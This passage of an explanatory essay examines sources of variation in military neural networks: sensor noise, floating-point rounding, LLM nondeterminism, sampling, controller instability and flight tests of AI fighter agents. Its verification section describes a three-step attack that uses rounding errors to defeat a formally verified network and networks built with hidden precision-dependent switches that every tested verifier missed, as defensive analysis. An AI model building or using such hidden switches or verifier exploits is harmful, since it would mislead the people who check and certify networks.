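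Ideally, one would prove that an image-recognition network reports a tank when, and only when, the picture shows one. The output condition is easy to state, but the input condition requires a formula that picks out, from the 10^362,507 possible pictures, exactly those that show a tank. No one knows such a formula, and anyone who did could use it as a perfect tank detector without training a network. Developers use machine learning for this task because they can supply examples of tanks but cannot define a tank in terms of pixels.

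The usual substitute is to start from labelled photographs and prove that the network's answer stays the same when each one is slightly altered. This requires no definition of a tank, since a person has already labelled each photograph. But the proof does not cover novel inputs such as the bus, which is not a slightly altered version of any tank or car photograph.

A more ambitious substitute places another network, a generator, in front of the one under examination. The generator turns a few meaningful numbers into a picture, and the verifier treats the two networks as one, with those numbers as its input. In one set of problems in the 2026 contest, the generator takes a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings, and produces a camera image of a vehicle that far ahead. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier checks whether the estimate stays close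 to the requested distance. Of 21 questions, the best programs proved the property in 8, found violations in 12 and left one open. Another set concerns a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway by camera. Nine programs settled all 60 questions in that set, with 59 proofs and one violation.

With a generator, an engineer can check the effect of distance, position or lighting, which is far closer to what a commander wants to know than the effect of changing a pixel value by 2 steps. But the proof applies only to pictures the generator can produce, and the generator is itself a trained network, limited by its own examples. If its training pictures all came from summer, a proof over its entire range of inputs may not cover any vehicles in snow.

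## Where randomness enters: sensors, arithmetic and sampling

Every proof and test described so far starts from an input that someone chose, but in a weapon the input comes from a sensor. A processor then does the network's arithmetic, and further software turns the resulting score into a decision. Variation can enter at each of these steps, even though the weights stay the same.

### Noise in the measurement

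Photons reach a camera pixel at irregular intervals, so a pixel that collects 100 on average may collect 90 in one exposure and 110 in the next. Heat in the electronics adds more variation. Two pictures of a parked vehicle taken a moment apart from the same spot therefore differ slightly.

Suppose the one-unit network gets its lengths from a sensor whose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 m. About two thirds of the readings then lie within 0.3 m of the true length. The network reports a tank whenever the reading exceeds 5 m, so for an object of true length L

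P(tank) = Φ((L − 5) / 0.3),

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies less than x standard deviations above its mean.

| Object | True length | Distance from the 5 m line, in standard deviations | Looks that produce a "tank" report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4.0 m | −3.3 | 0.04% |
| Object on the line | 5.0 m | 0 | 50% |
| Slightly longer object | 5.3 m | 1 | 84% |
| Tank | 7.0 m | 6.7 | practically all |
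| Bus | 12.0 m | 23.3 | practically all |

Near the dividing line, the noise makes the weapon as a whole stochastic. Two looks at the same 5.3 m object can produce different reports, and nobody can predict which report a given look will produce. Further from the line, the noise hardly matters. It causes a false report for a 4 m car in about one look in 2,300. The bus always counts as a tank, because a reading would have to be 7 m too short to change that.

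Averaging nine independent readings reduces the standard deviation of the random error to 0.3 / √9 = 0.1 m, so the 5.3 m object counts as a tank in 99.9 per cent of cases instead of 84. A better sensor would not bring the two networks closer to agreement, because the one-unit network would still report a tank for the bus, whereas the two-unit network would do so in only one look in 2,300, even without averaging.

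Some sensor errors are systematic rather than random. If a technician mounts the sensor badly and every reading comes out 0.3 m too long, a 5.0 m object counts as a tank in 84 per cent of looks. Calibration can correct this error, but averaging the readings cannot.

If the weapon stores each sensor reading, investigators can separate the sensor's contribution from the network's by running the same network on the stored reading. They should get the same report, even for the 5.0 m object, provided the computer does the arithmetic in the same way both times, which engineers can't take for granted.

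### Why the order of addition matters

Computers usually store the numbers in a network in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and a scale. The computer rounds the result of each operation to fit this form, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total.

Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, explain this with a toy system that keeps one significant digit. It can hold every whole number up to 10 but only multiples of 10 beyond that, so 7 + 4 comes out as 10. Suppose the last step of a network in this system is to add 7, 4 and −10:

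(7 + 4) − 10 = 10 − 10 = 0

7 + (4 − 10) = 7 − 6 = 1

The exact sum is 1. If the network classifies an object as a tank when the total is above 0, it does so when the numbers are added in the second order but not in the first, with the same weights and the same input.

Real computers keep more digits, about seven in the common 32-bit format, but the order of addition can still change the total. Researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, shuffled them 10,000 times and added them up after each shuffle. They got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, September 2025).

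Adding the same numbers in the same order gives the same total every time, so randomness enters only if something uncontrolled determines the order.

### What changes the order

A processor with many cores splits a long sum into parts and combines the partial totals. If each core adds its part as soon as it finishes, the order of addition depends on which core finishes first and can vary from run to run. Thinking Machines Lab points out that most current software avoids this variation, which engineers often blame for irregular results, by combining the parts in a fixed order. When the company repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU), the results were identical to the last bit.

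The type of chip also affects the order. Schlögl and colleagues ran image classifiers on 75 hardware configurations and obtained up to 26 different sets of output scores for one fixed network and one fixed image. Each of the 64 configurations that used ordinary processors (CPUs) always reproduced its own result. But results differed between these configurations, which formed 3 to 16 groups with matching results, depending on the network. The main cause was that some chips can add more numbers in a single step than others, which changes how the numbers are grouped in the sum.

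The other 11 configurations used GPUs. No two of them gave the same scores, and in 39 of 99 cases the scores also varied between runs on the same GPU. Schlögl and colleagues traced this to how the software chose among several algorithms for applying a network's filters to an image. To save time, it tried each one once just before the first inference and then used the fastest. Which one was fastest could depend on what else the machine was doing at that moment. On one GPU, 33 runs of the same network on the same image used six different sequences of algorithms and gave four different outputs.

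This last case is fully stochastic, because uncontrolled variation enters the computation. A weapon whose software selected its algorithms this way at each start-up might compute slightly different scores from one mission to the next. A developer can prevent this with a setting that makes the software use the first available algorithm instead of the fastest. The experiments used a version of TensorFlow that is now several years old, on servers and desktop machines, so they cannot show how common the problem is on weapons hardware.

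The differences between machines are regular enough to identify which machine produced a result, which would be impossible if they were purely random. Schlögl and colleagues could tell from the scores which of their GPUs had produced them, and *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to the hardware and software that run language models.

### Language models at temperature zero

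Rounding has its most visible effects in large language models, the networks behind chatbots. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token instead of drawing one at random.

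Thinking Machines Lab asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Because each token becomes part of the next input, texts that differ in one token can go on to differ in many more.

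The answers varied because the number of requests that the computer was handling at once varied. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The software divides up its sums differently for large and small batches, which changes the rounding. The server is deterministic to its operator, since the same set of requests always produces the same answers. But a single user doesn't know or control what other people are asking, so to that user the answers vary unpredictably.

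The company then rewrote the relevant parts of the software so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were the same. The change made the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, adopted the same approach. The rewritten software could still give different answers on different types of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents a method that removes this difference too by using only a basic operation that every GPU following the standard must round in the same way.

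Numerical precision also has a large effect. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four language models at temperature zero in three number formats. They tested each format on 12 configurations, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. With BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI work, one model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 configurations. With the 32-bit format FP32, it was zero. On the other problem sets, FP32 left differences of less than half a percentage point.

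In one pair of answers, a rounding difference changed which word the model ranked first. In one configuration, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another, it gave "have" 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent, and the two texts diverged from that point.

Yuan and colleagues attribute such differences to parallel threads that finish in varying order. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this explanation is incomplete, because a typical language model contains no step in which such a race affects the result. The experiments seem to favour the company's account, since fixing the order for every batch size was enough to make all 1,000 answers agree. The dispute affects whether the differences should be called "random", because someone who records the batch size can reproduce its effect exactly, while a race between threads leaves no such record.

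### How often a classification would change

Unlike a language model, a targeting classifier does not feed its answer back into its next input. A rounding difference can change that answer only if the scores of two classes are almost equal.

Schlögl and colleagues found that different processors rarely give a natural image different labels. In one of their presentations, an image of a shirt scores 0.98742348 on two Intel processors and 0.98742346 on one from AMD, a difference too small to change the label. To get different labels, they had to search for an artificial image on the boundary between two classes. The Intel processors labelled that image "Shirt", with a score of 0.50000011, and the AMD processor labelled it "Coat", with a score of 0.49999996.

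In the running example, sensor noise changes the report far more often than differences in computer arithmetic do. Near 5 m, consecutive 32-bit numbers are about half a micrometre apart. Suppose two computers can disagree about a reading that lies within one such step of the dividing line. Even for an object exactly 5.0 m long, the worst case, sensor noise puts fewer than two readings in a million that close to the line, but it changes the report in half of all looks.

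In BF16, the step near 5 m is about 3 cm, and roughly 8 readings in 100 would fall within one step of the line. Using a coarser format to save memory or power therefore makes disagreements between machines much more likely, but only for objects already close to the line. The bus is 7 m from the line, and the network gives the same wrong answer for it in either format.

In *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the same medical networks on one processor and on several working together. In one test, the single processor labelled an image as an abdominal CT scan and a pair of GPUs labelled it as a chest X-ray. The two setups disagreed on 21 to 43 per cent of the images tried with networks that take only images, and on 32 to 98 per cent with networks that take images and text.

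For each scan, Wang and colleagues searched for a slight alteration such that the first machine would still label it correctly and the second would not. The percentages show how often that search succeeded, not how often ordinary scans receive different labels. Wang and colleagues agree that a numerical difference is harmless if the leading class is well ahead. Their results show that many ordinary images can be altered slightly so that two machines label them differently, and an opponent could search for such alterations. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, describes crafted images of this type that a network might classify as a cat when using Intel's mathematical software and as a dog when using Nvidia's.

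### Getting the same bits every time on board

A computation is bitwise reproducible if repeating it gives outputs identical to the last binary digit. Several of the causes of variation described above are easier to avoid in a weapon than on a server. A missile's processor is not shared among thousands of users, and its makers can fix the batch size, the type of chip, the algorithms and the software version. A computer set up this way resembles the CPU machines in the 2023 experiments, whose outputs did not vary from one run to the next.

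Engineers can also replace floating-point numbers with whole numbers. If the one-unit network works in centimetres, a 7 m tank gives max(0, 700 − 400) − 100 = 200. Whole-number addition involves no rounding, so the order of the additions doesn't affect the result as long as the total fits in the space set aside for it. This is usually easy to arrange, because the product of two 8-bit whole numbers is at most 16,384 and a 32-bit total has room for about 131,000 of those. Schlögl and colleagues cite earlier work in which converting to whole-number arithmetic removed all deviations between machines.

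The conversion, known as quantisation, changes the network slightly. If a designer rounded all lengths to whole metres, a 5.4 m object would count as 5 m and the network would no longer report a tank. The quantised network would give this answer on every chip and every run, but the network that the developers trained would have reported a tank, so tests on the original don't fully cover the quantised version. A faulty conversion can cause worse errors. *Scalpel* (2025), an investigation of the software that runs neural networks in cars, found cases in which parameters did not match after conversion and the network gave inconsistent or meaningless results. It also lists precision errors, and in some cases randomness, as causes.

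Fixing the network and the chip does not guarantee reproducible results. *Why can 2 times 3 sometimes equal 7 with Android's Neural Network* (2021), an engineer's account of running networks on different processors, notes that an auditor who wants to replay a car's decisions exactly needs to know the version of every driver involved (a driver is a program through which software controls a chip). An inquiry into a strike would need the same information. The FAA assures learned systems version by version, so it would make sense to count the number format, the compiled program and the chip as part of the version. Otherwise a routine software update could change the function the aircraft computes without changing the weights.

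### Proofs made for exact arithmetic

A proof about a network usually assumes exact arithmetic, but the weapon's computer rounds its numbers. Exact arithmetic proves that the one-unit network never reports "tank" for an object up to 5 m long, because z is 0 at 5 m and lower for anything shorter. If a computer's rounding made z a ten-millionth too high at 5 m, that computer would report a tank, and the proof would be false for it. The earlier proof, for objects up to 4.5 m, would still hold, because z is at most −0.5 for those objects and no plausible rounding error could raise it above 0.

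Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned this gap into an attack. Their target was a verifier for small pixel changes, and their method has three steps:

1. They took an image that the verifier had declared safe and dimmed it until the verifier only just still declared it safe.
2. They had the verifier find the permitted alteration that came closest to changing the network's answer.
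3. They made random adjustments of less than a millionth to the pixel values of that altered image, until rounding errors pushed the network over the boundary.

The result was an image that the verifier had ruled out. The experiment used 32 handwritten digits and 32 small colour photographs, each tested with five ways of computing the same network. The method succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, 16 with digits and 66 with photographs. One fast algorithm for applying filters, which rounds more heavily than the others, accounted for 32 of the successes.

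The dimmed images were made to lie at the very edge of what the verifier could prove, so they provide little evidence about typical images. A second verifier, which uses looser limits and therefore proves less, certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the dimmed ones. But two years later, *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reported violations for unaltered test images.

Jia and Rinard warn that leaving a margin, for instance by proving safety for changes of up to 0.1 and claiming it only up to 0.09999, guarantees nothing, because a network can magnify a rounding error by any factor its weights allow. They suggest quantised networks instead, in which all intermediate results must be multiples of some step. If the step is more than twice the largest possible rounding error, rounding to the nearest multiple restores the exact value, so the running network computes the same numbers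 that the proof assumes.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed what a dishonest supplier could do with the gap. Consider the sum

2^24 + 1 − 2^24.

A computer that calculates 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 from left to right gets 0 with 32-bit floating-point numbers and 1 with 64-bit ones. In the 32-bit format, 16,777,217 has one binary digit too many, so rounding removes the 1. A network that contains this sum can therefore behave differently at the two precisions. The order of addition can change the results of other sums in the same way. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden switches of this kind, which classified correctly in exact arithmetic but wrongly on a chosen type of machine, and every verifier they tested missed the switch.

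As a remedy, they propose verifying the deployed computation. They show that limits calculated layer by layer remain valid for the real machine if its order of operations is fixed and the verifier follows the same order. If the order is unknown or varies, the limits may fail. Making inference bitwise reproducible therefore also makes proofs about it more trustworthy. In slides from 2026, the car-parts company Continental announced a verifier that covers varying orders of addition and detects these switches, with a publication still in preparation.

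### Drawing the answer by lot

The variation described so far is unwanted, but designers can also add randomness on purpose. The one-unit network's fixed rule in effect reports a tank whenever the score is above 0.5. With sampling, the software would instead draw a random number between 0 and 1 and report a tank whenever that number fell below the score. It would report the 7 m tank, which scores 0.88, as a tank in 88 per cent of looks, the car in 27 per cent and the bus in 99.9 per cent. Sampling would make the network's right answers less reliable and would almost never correct its mistake about the bus.

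A setting called the temperature, T, controls how much the draw matters. The software divides z by T before it computes the score:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)).

For the 7 m tank, where z is 2, the score is 0.73 at T = 2, 0.88 at T = 1 and 0.98 at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the tank's score approaches 1 and the car's approaches 0. The draw then has no influence, and the network follows its original rule again. A language model divides the scores of all possible next tokens by T in the same way, so a high temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be selected, and at temperature zero the model always selects the highest-scoring one.

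Even the draw is usually computed, by a pseudo-random number generator that starts from a number called the seed and produces a sequence that looks irregular but is always the same for the same seed. If the first draw is 0.42, the 7 m tank counts as a tank, and if the second is 0.93, it doesn't. Restarting with the same seed produces the same two draws. A sampling system is therefore deterministic if the seed is part of the recorded internal state, and stochastic if the seed comes from something nobody controls or records, such as the exact time of a request. Yuan and colleagues caution that a fixed seed is not always enough, because a change in the order of computation can also change the order in which the program uses its random numbers.

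An image classifier does not need sampling because the designer wants only the best-supported class, though some learned controllers draw their actions at random. Sampling is useful in language models because many continuations of a text are acceptable. Always taking the most probable token tends to produce flat, repetitive prose, and someone who wants several drafts or several attempts at a problem needs them to differ. Yuan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 in part of their work. They recommend that researchers with the resources run a model many times with sampling and publish the average and the spread, because a single run at temperature zero can make the result look more precise than it is.

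Rounding hardly affects a single answer when the model samples its words. If "have" has a probability of 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent, the model picks them almost equally often, even if rounding reverses their order.

### Language models in military planning

Sampling therefore matters for weapons mainly where armed forces use language models. In *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, Varella (2026) says the US military used Claude, Anthropic's language model, in its war on Iran. She also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the military used Claude in the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela. Varella covers the UN talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapon systems for a disarmament group that campaigns for a ban. She discusses both cases in connection with the use of AI for targeting, but does not describe what the model did in either.

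Planning and advice are better documented uses, at least in demonstrations. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, whose data end in 2024, list Scale AI's Defense Llama and the Chinese military's ChatBIT as systems for command, targeting and report synthesis. Both had been demonstrated but not deployed.

Neither source identifies a language model that selects targets inside a weapon. Secrecy may be one reason, and size is probably another. The model in the Feynman experiment has 235 billion weights, about 1,700 times as many as the image classifier VGG16, and needs hardware that would not fit in a small drone. Size is not a permanent obstacle, because much smaller language models exist.

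Anthropic prohibits the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons without human oversight, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current systems are "simply not reliable enough" for that purpose. The US government responded by designating the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI then reached its own agreement with the US Department of War. According to the alleged wording quoted by Varella, the agreement rules out independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, but leaves open cases where none of them does.

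When a sampling model is used for planning, the random draw happens before any weapon is launched. The model may summarise the same intelligence reports differently, or rank targets in a different order, each time it is run, and an officer may see only one result. If a target from that list is then given to a weapon with a frozen network, the weapon's computation can be perfectly repeatable even though the choice of where to send it depended partly on a random number. To reconstruct what happened, an investigator would need the planning model's version, settings and seed as well as the weapon's recordings.

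The sources of variation differ in how far engineers can remove them:

| Source | Random? | Can engineers switch it off? | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Yes | No, but better sensors and averaging reduce it | Wrong answers far from the dividing line, such as the bus |
| Miscalibrated sensor | No, the error is constant | Yes, by calibration | Ordinary sensor noise |
| Order of addition that depends on timing or server load | Yes, for anyone who can't control or record the cause | Yes, by fixing the algorithm and the order, at some cost in speed | A repeatable result that still contains rounding error |
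| Different chips or software versions | No, if each repeats its own result | Yes, by using one configuration or whole-number arithmetic | Small differences from the network that the developers trained |
| Sampling from the scores | Yes, unless someone fixes the seed | Yes, by setting the temperature to zero | The scores themselves, including confident wrong ones |

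## Networks that steer: how small differences grow in flight

If sensor noise or rounding changes the report on a 5 m object, the effect ends with that report. But when a network steers an aircraft, each command moves the aircraft, which changes the next readings and therefore the next command. A difference too small for any sensor to detect can grow from step to step until the aircraft ends up in a completely different place, even if nothing on board draws a random number.

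### Random actions in training, fixed actions in use

Developers of air-combat agents often use reinforcement learning. The policy, the rule that maps situations to actions, begins by flying badly in a simulator. Training then adjusts its weights so that actions followed by a high score become more common. According to *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (El Mabsout, 2022), simulators are used because these methods need a great deal of experience and trial and error is unsafe on a real machine. Centaur, the agent that flew the Gripen E, trains by self-play, practising against versions of itself. Helsing (2025) claims that it gains decades of virtual combat experience in as little as 24 hours.

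Many policies of this type output a probability distribution over actions. Take a network that controls only the bank angle. From the readings s it computes a mean μ(s) and a standard deviation σ(s), and in training the software picks the angle

a = μ(s) + σ(s) × ε,

where ε is a fresh random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the network outputs a mean of 20° and a standard deviation of 5°, a draw of 0.6 gives a bank of 23° and a draw of −1.2 gives 14°.

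An agent that always banked at 20° would find out how well 20° works and nothing about 23°. Suppose the 23° turn earns a higher score than expected. A common family of methods, called policy gradient, then pushes the mean towards the action that did well:

new μ = μ + η × A × (a − μ) / σ²

Here A is the amount by which the score beat expectations, and η sets the size of the step. With A = 2 and η = 1, the mean moves to 20 + 2 × 3/25 = 20.24°. If the turn had fallen short by the same amount, the mean would have moved to 19.76°. (In practice the training changes the weights, which shifts the mean in this direction.)

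After training there is nothing left to explore, so engineers can drop the draw and use

a = μ(s).

The aircraft now banks at 20° whenever the readings and the internal state are the same. Other policies choose among a few set actions, for example left with a probability of 0.1, straight on with 0.3 and right with 0.6. The fixed version of such a policy always takes the most probable action, which in this example is right. It does not average the actions, because if a policy put 51 per cent on passing a hill to the left and 49 per cent on passing it to the right, the average would steer the aircraft into the hill.

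Some methods don't need a random policy. El Mabsout describes algorithms that learn from stored experience, so the policy that explores can differ from the one being trained. Agents trained with the same rewards can still learn quite different behaviour depending on the random seed, but each is deterministic once engineers freeze its weights and stop sampling its actions at random.

A developer may keep the random draw to make the aircraft harder to predict. In rock-paper-scissors, any fixed choice loses to an opponent who knows it, and a fighter aircraft that always breaks left in the same position has a similar weakness. Nobody can therefore tell from the words "neural network" or "reinforcement learning" whether an aircraft's policy is deterministic.

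### A controller that leaves its own training data

Steering takes place in a control loop, where a system senses, acts, and then senses a situation its own action has changed. Pinto describes the conventional version as software that runs periodically, at a pace set by the physical process. Its predictions are fairly accurate because they cover only the near future, whereas a plan for a whole mission depends on much less certain predictions.

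A drone with one steering rule is enough to show what can go wrong. Let x be its distance to the right of the planned track, in metres. Suppose the drone is unstable, so that x doubles at every step unless the controller subtracts a correction u:

next x = 2x − u

The controller is a network of two units, and the same rule applies in mirror image on the left:

u = 1.5 max(0, x) − 1.5 max(0, x − 1)

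During training the drone never strayed more than 1 m. Within that range the correction is 1.5x, so the next offset is 2x − 1.5x = 0.5x and the error halves at every step. Beyond 1 m the second unit cancels any further increase, so the correction stays at 1.5. The training data did not determine this part of the rule, just as it did not determine the classifier's answer for the bus.

If a gust pushes the drone 1.4 m off its track, the next offsets are 1.3, 1.1, 0.7 and 0.35 m, and the drone returns to its track. If the gust pushes it 1.6 m off, the next offsets are 1.7, 1.9, 2.3, 3.1 and 4.7 m. The stronger gust takes the drone only 0.6 m outside its training range, but the controller's corrections are too weak to stop it drifting further. Each correction is exactly repeatable. An opponent could also push the drone outside that range deliberately, and Pinto lists forcing a system outside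 its design conditions as a possible physical attack.

The drone's errors can also grow within its training range. El Mabsout discusses the "sim-to-real gap", the difference between a simulator and the machine it imitates. Suppose the real drone's offset grows by a factor of 2.6 per step where the simulator assumed 2. With the controller's correction of 1.5x, the next offset is 2.6x − 1.5x = 1.1x. A controller that halved every error in simulation would then increase it by 10 per cent at every step.

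### Doubling and halving

Two starting points one ten-millionth of a metre apart are the same for any practical purpose. If the difference doubles at every step, it is

0.0000001 × 2²³ ≈ 0.84 m after 23 steps,

0.0000001 × 2²⁴ ≈ 1.68 m after 24.

If it halves instead, after 24 steps it is about six millionths of a billionth of a metre, and it has effectively vanished.

The drone's controller does both. At exactly 1.5 m, the correction only just holds the drone in place, since 2 × 1.5 − 1.5 = 1.5. Suppose one drone starts a ten-millionth of a metre closer to the track than that, and another starts a ten-millionth of a metre further away.

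| Step | Offset after starting at 1.4999999 m | Offset after starting at 1.5000001 m |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4999 m | 1.5001 m |
| 20 | 1.395 m | 1.605 m |
| 22 | 1.081 m | 1.919 m |
| 24 | 0.331 m | 3.178 m |
| 30 | 0.005 m | 108.9 m |

For the first ten steps, an observer could not tell the two flights apart. After thirty steps, one drone is half a centimetre from its track and the other is more than 100 m away. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1.5 are slightly more than a ten-millionth apart, so rounding alone could determine which outcome occurs.

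A system has sensitive dependence on initial conditions if starting points can end up far apart however close together they begin. When the motion also stays within bounds and never settles into a repeating pattern, mathematicians call it chaotic. A standard example is a heading that doubles at each step, with 360° subtracted whenever it passes a full circle. Two headings that start a ten-millionth of a degree apart differ by more than a degree after 24 steps, and within another ten or so they are effectively unrelated. The rule has no random element and fits on one line. Chaos is therefore a different obstacle to prediction from the size of a neural network, because everyone can know the function here and the only difficulty is knowing the input precisely enough.

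### When feedback keeps differences small

With a correction of kx, the drone's next offset is (2 − k)x. Differences shrink if 2 − k is between −1 and 1, which means k is between 1 and 3. At k = 0.5 the correction is too weak, and the offset grows by 50% at each step. At k = 3.5 it is too strong, and the drone swings from side to side, each swing 50% larger than the last. When k is between 1 and 3, feedback also limits the effect of repeated disturbances. If the error halves at every step and a gust adds up to 1 cm each time, the gusts never add more than 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 cm to the error.

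The correction must also arrive on time. If it is based on the previous reading instead of the current one, the rule becomes

next x = 2x − k × (previous x),

and no value of k will bring the drone back to its track. Pinto notes that the time from sensor to actuator is hard to predict, partly because it depends on where the computer has stored its data. El Mabsout cites work on a small drone whose standard flight software ran at an irregular rate. The experimenters rewrote its scheduling and improved response times by 60 per cent in certain scenarios. Irregular timing is a source of variation that bitwise reproducible inference does not remove. The network may compute exactly the same command twice, but a command that takes effect a moment later meets an aircraft in a different place.

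Control engineers prove that a loop is stable by finding a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, and showing that the controller makes it fall at every step. For the drone, the distance from the track can serve as this function. It falls whenever the drone is less than 1.5 m away, so every flight that starts within that limit returns to the track. Engineers call such a set of starting points a region of attraction.

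The same idea works for some learned controllers. El Mabsout describes a method in which one network learns a Lyapunov function for the controller and a solver then looks for points where the function fails to fall. If the solver finds none, the proof holds. In some cases the provable region of attraction was 600 per cent larger than with a common conventional controller. But one application of a similar method took three days on a powerful machine, and El Mabsout puts the practical limit at about the complexity of a four-rotor drone. A fighter in combat is well beyond that limit.

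Another approach limits how steeply the network's output can change. If inputs that differ by d always give outputs that differ by at most γd, and γ is small enough, the loop can absorb small differences. According to El Mabsout, the Neural Lander project used this limit on a network that predicted how the air behaves near the ground, to help land a four-rotor drone. Controllers built without the limit gave unexpected outputs and sometimes caused crashes. The landing error with the limit was 0.007 m, compared with 0.072 m for the conventional baseline. The stability proof assumes that the network's prediction error never exceeds some finite bound, even in conditions absent from its training data. El Mabsout calls this a strong assumption, and it seems to assume away much of the original problem.

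### Is chaos a kind of chance?

El Mabsout counts chaos as aleatory uncertainty, alongside missing measurements and irregular timing, and uses "epistemic" for uncertainty from errors in the model, such as leaving out air resistance. Calling chaos aleatory looks odd at first, since the doubling heading is fully deterministic. As with the die, the doubt comes from not knowing the exact starting point, which would make it epistemic.

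The two readings rest on different models. El Mabsout defines aleatory uncertainty by what the robot's sensors can observe, so the sensors are part of his model and their resolution is fixed. The opposite reading takes the equations of motion alone and treats the sensor as something an engineer could improve. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's test, whether the modeller sees a possibility of reducing the uncertainty, then gives an answer that depends on how far ahead the forecast has to reach. If an initial error of d metres doubles at every step, it reaches 1 m after

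n = log₂(1/d) steps.

A sensor ten times as accurate therefore adds only 3.3 steps to a useful forecast. Better measurement could realistically allow a forecast 15 steps ahead, but not 60, which would require knowing the drone's position to within 10⁻¹⁸ m, less than a thousandth of the width of a proton.

An engineer who takes the aleatory reading simulates thousands of flights from slightly different starts, reports the share that end badly and adds a safety margin. El Mabsout warns that this can make the controller overly conservative. On the epistemic reading, the engineer looks for better sensors and a better model of the airflow, records the exact state so that investigators can replay a flight, and searches for critical points such as the drone's 1.5 m.

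Only the statistical approach works for long forecasts, but it is a poor guide to causes. It might show that 2 per cent of the drone's flights diverge without showing that every one of them had passed 1.5 m. Anyone who took "aleatory" to mean that the controller itself was random might blame those losses on bad luck, even though a network that kept increasing its correction beyond 1 m would have prevented them all.

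### What has flown, and what the public can know about it

Learned air-combat controllers began flying real aircraft only recently. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which an agent from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. The trials needed no flight safeguards because no aircraft flew. It is impossible to tell from the score whether the winning agent sampled its actions at random.

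Flights in the X-62A, a modified F-16, followed in December 2022. The Vietnamese news site Soha, in *X-62 VISTA điều khiển bằng AI thực hiện thành công 27 vụ*, reports 12 flights that month, with simulated combat at short and long range inside set airspace boundaries, and 21 in the 2023 campaign. That campaign included the first dogfight against a crewed F-16, in which the aircraft closed to about 600 m at a combined speed of some 1,900 km/h. A pilot in the X-62A could switch the agent off at any moment. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that the Air Force Secretary, Frank Kendall, rode along in May 2024 while the agent pursued another jet at more than 550 miles an hour. According to Soha, engineers can quickly change the control algorithms between flights, so the 21 flights may not all have tested the same frozen network.

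Until this year the X-62A's agents typically worked with simulated sensor data. In April 2026 a programme called HAVE HEAT, which the Air Force disclosed in August, tested them with a real infrared sensor carried in a pod. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. The target was a live T-38 jet and the readings were noisy, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*, which adds that a safety pilot is aboard on all the test flights. With a real sensor, no two intercepts can begin from exactly the same input, even if the policy is deterministic. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) calls the agent's performance reliable, but it doesn't give the number of failed attempts or the number of times a pilot stepped in, so readers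 can't work out a success rate from the 27 intercepts.

The US Air Force is also converting ordinary F-16s under a programme called VENOM. The modified aircraft first flew in June 2026, and a month later an agent took control in the air while a pilot monitored it from the cockpit (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*). DARPA (2026) says the pilot can change between human and AI control with a switch, and that the jet's core software is unchanged. Several agents will fly together in the next phase. Brigadier General James Valpiani, DARPA's programme manager, said "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI will perform and how far people can trust it in war.

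The Gripen E flights of May and June 2025 had similar safeguards, with simulated weapons and a safety pilot who could take back control at all times. The War Zone adds that the testers varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, and in some runs cut off the data from a supporting radar aircraft. Accounts conflict on whether the AI agent, Centaur, or the pilot was flying. Helsing says that Centaur had full control of the aircraft. According to Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’*, the first two tests took place via a simulator, and in the third a pilot followed the agent's commands. But Jennings's *Saab, Helsing progress Project Beyond to equip Gripen E with AI* quotes Saab's Peter Nilsson as saying that a Gripen E took off with the agent aboard on 28 May. Perhaps only the opponent was simulated in the first two flights, which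 would resolve most of the conflict. Who was flying matters because a pilot who carries out each command is part of the control loop and can damp an error before it grows.

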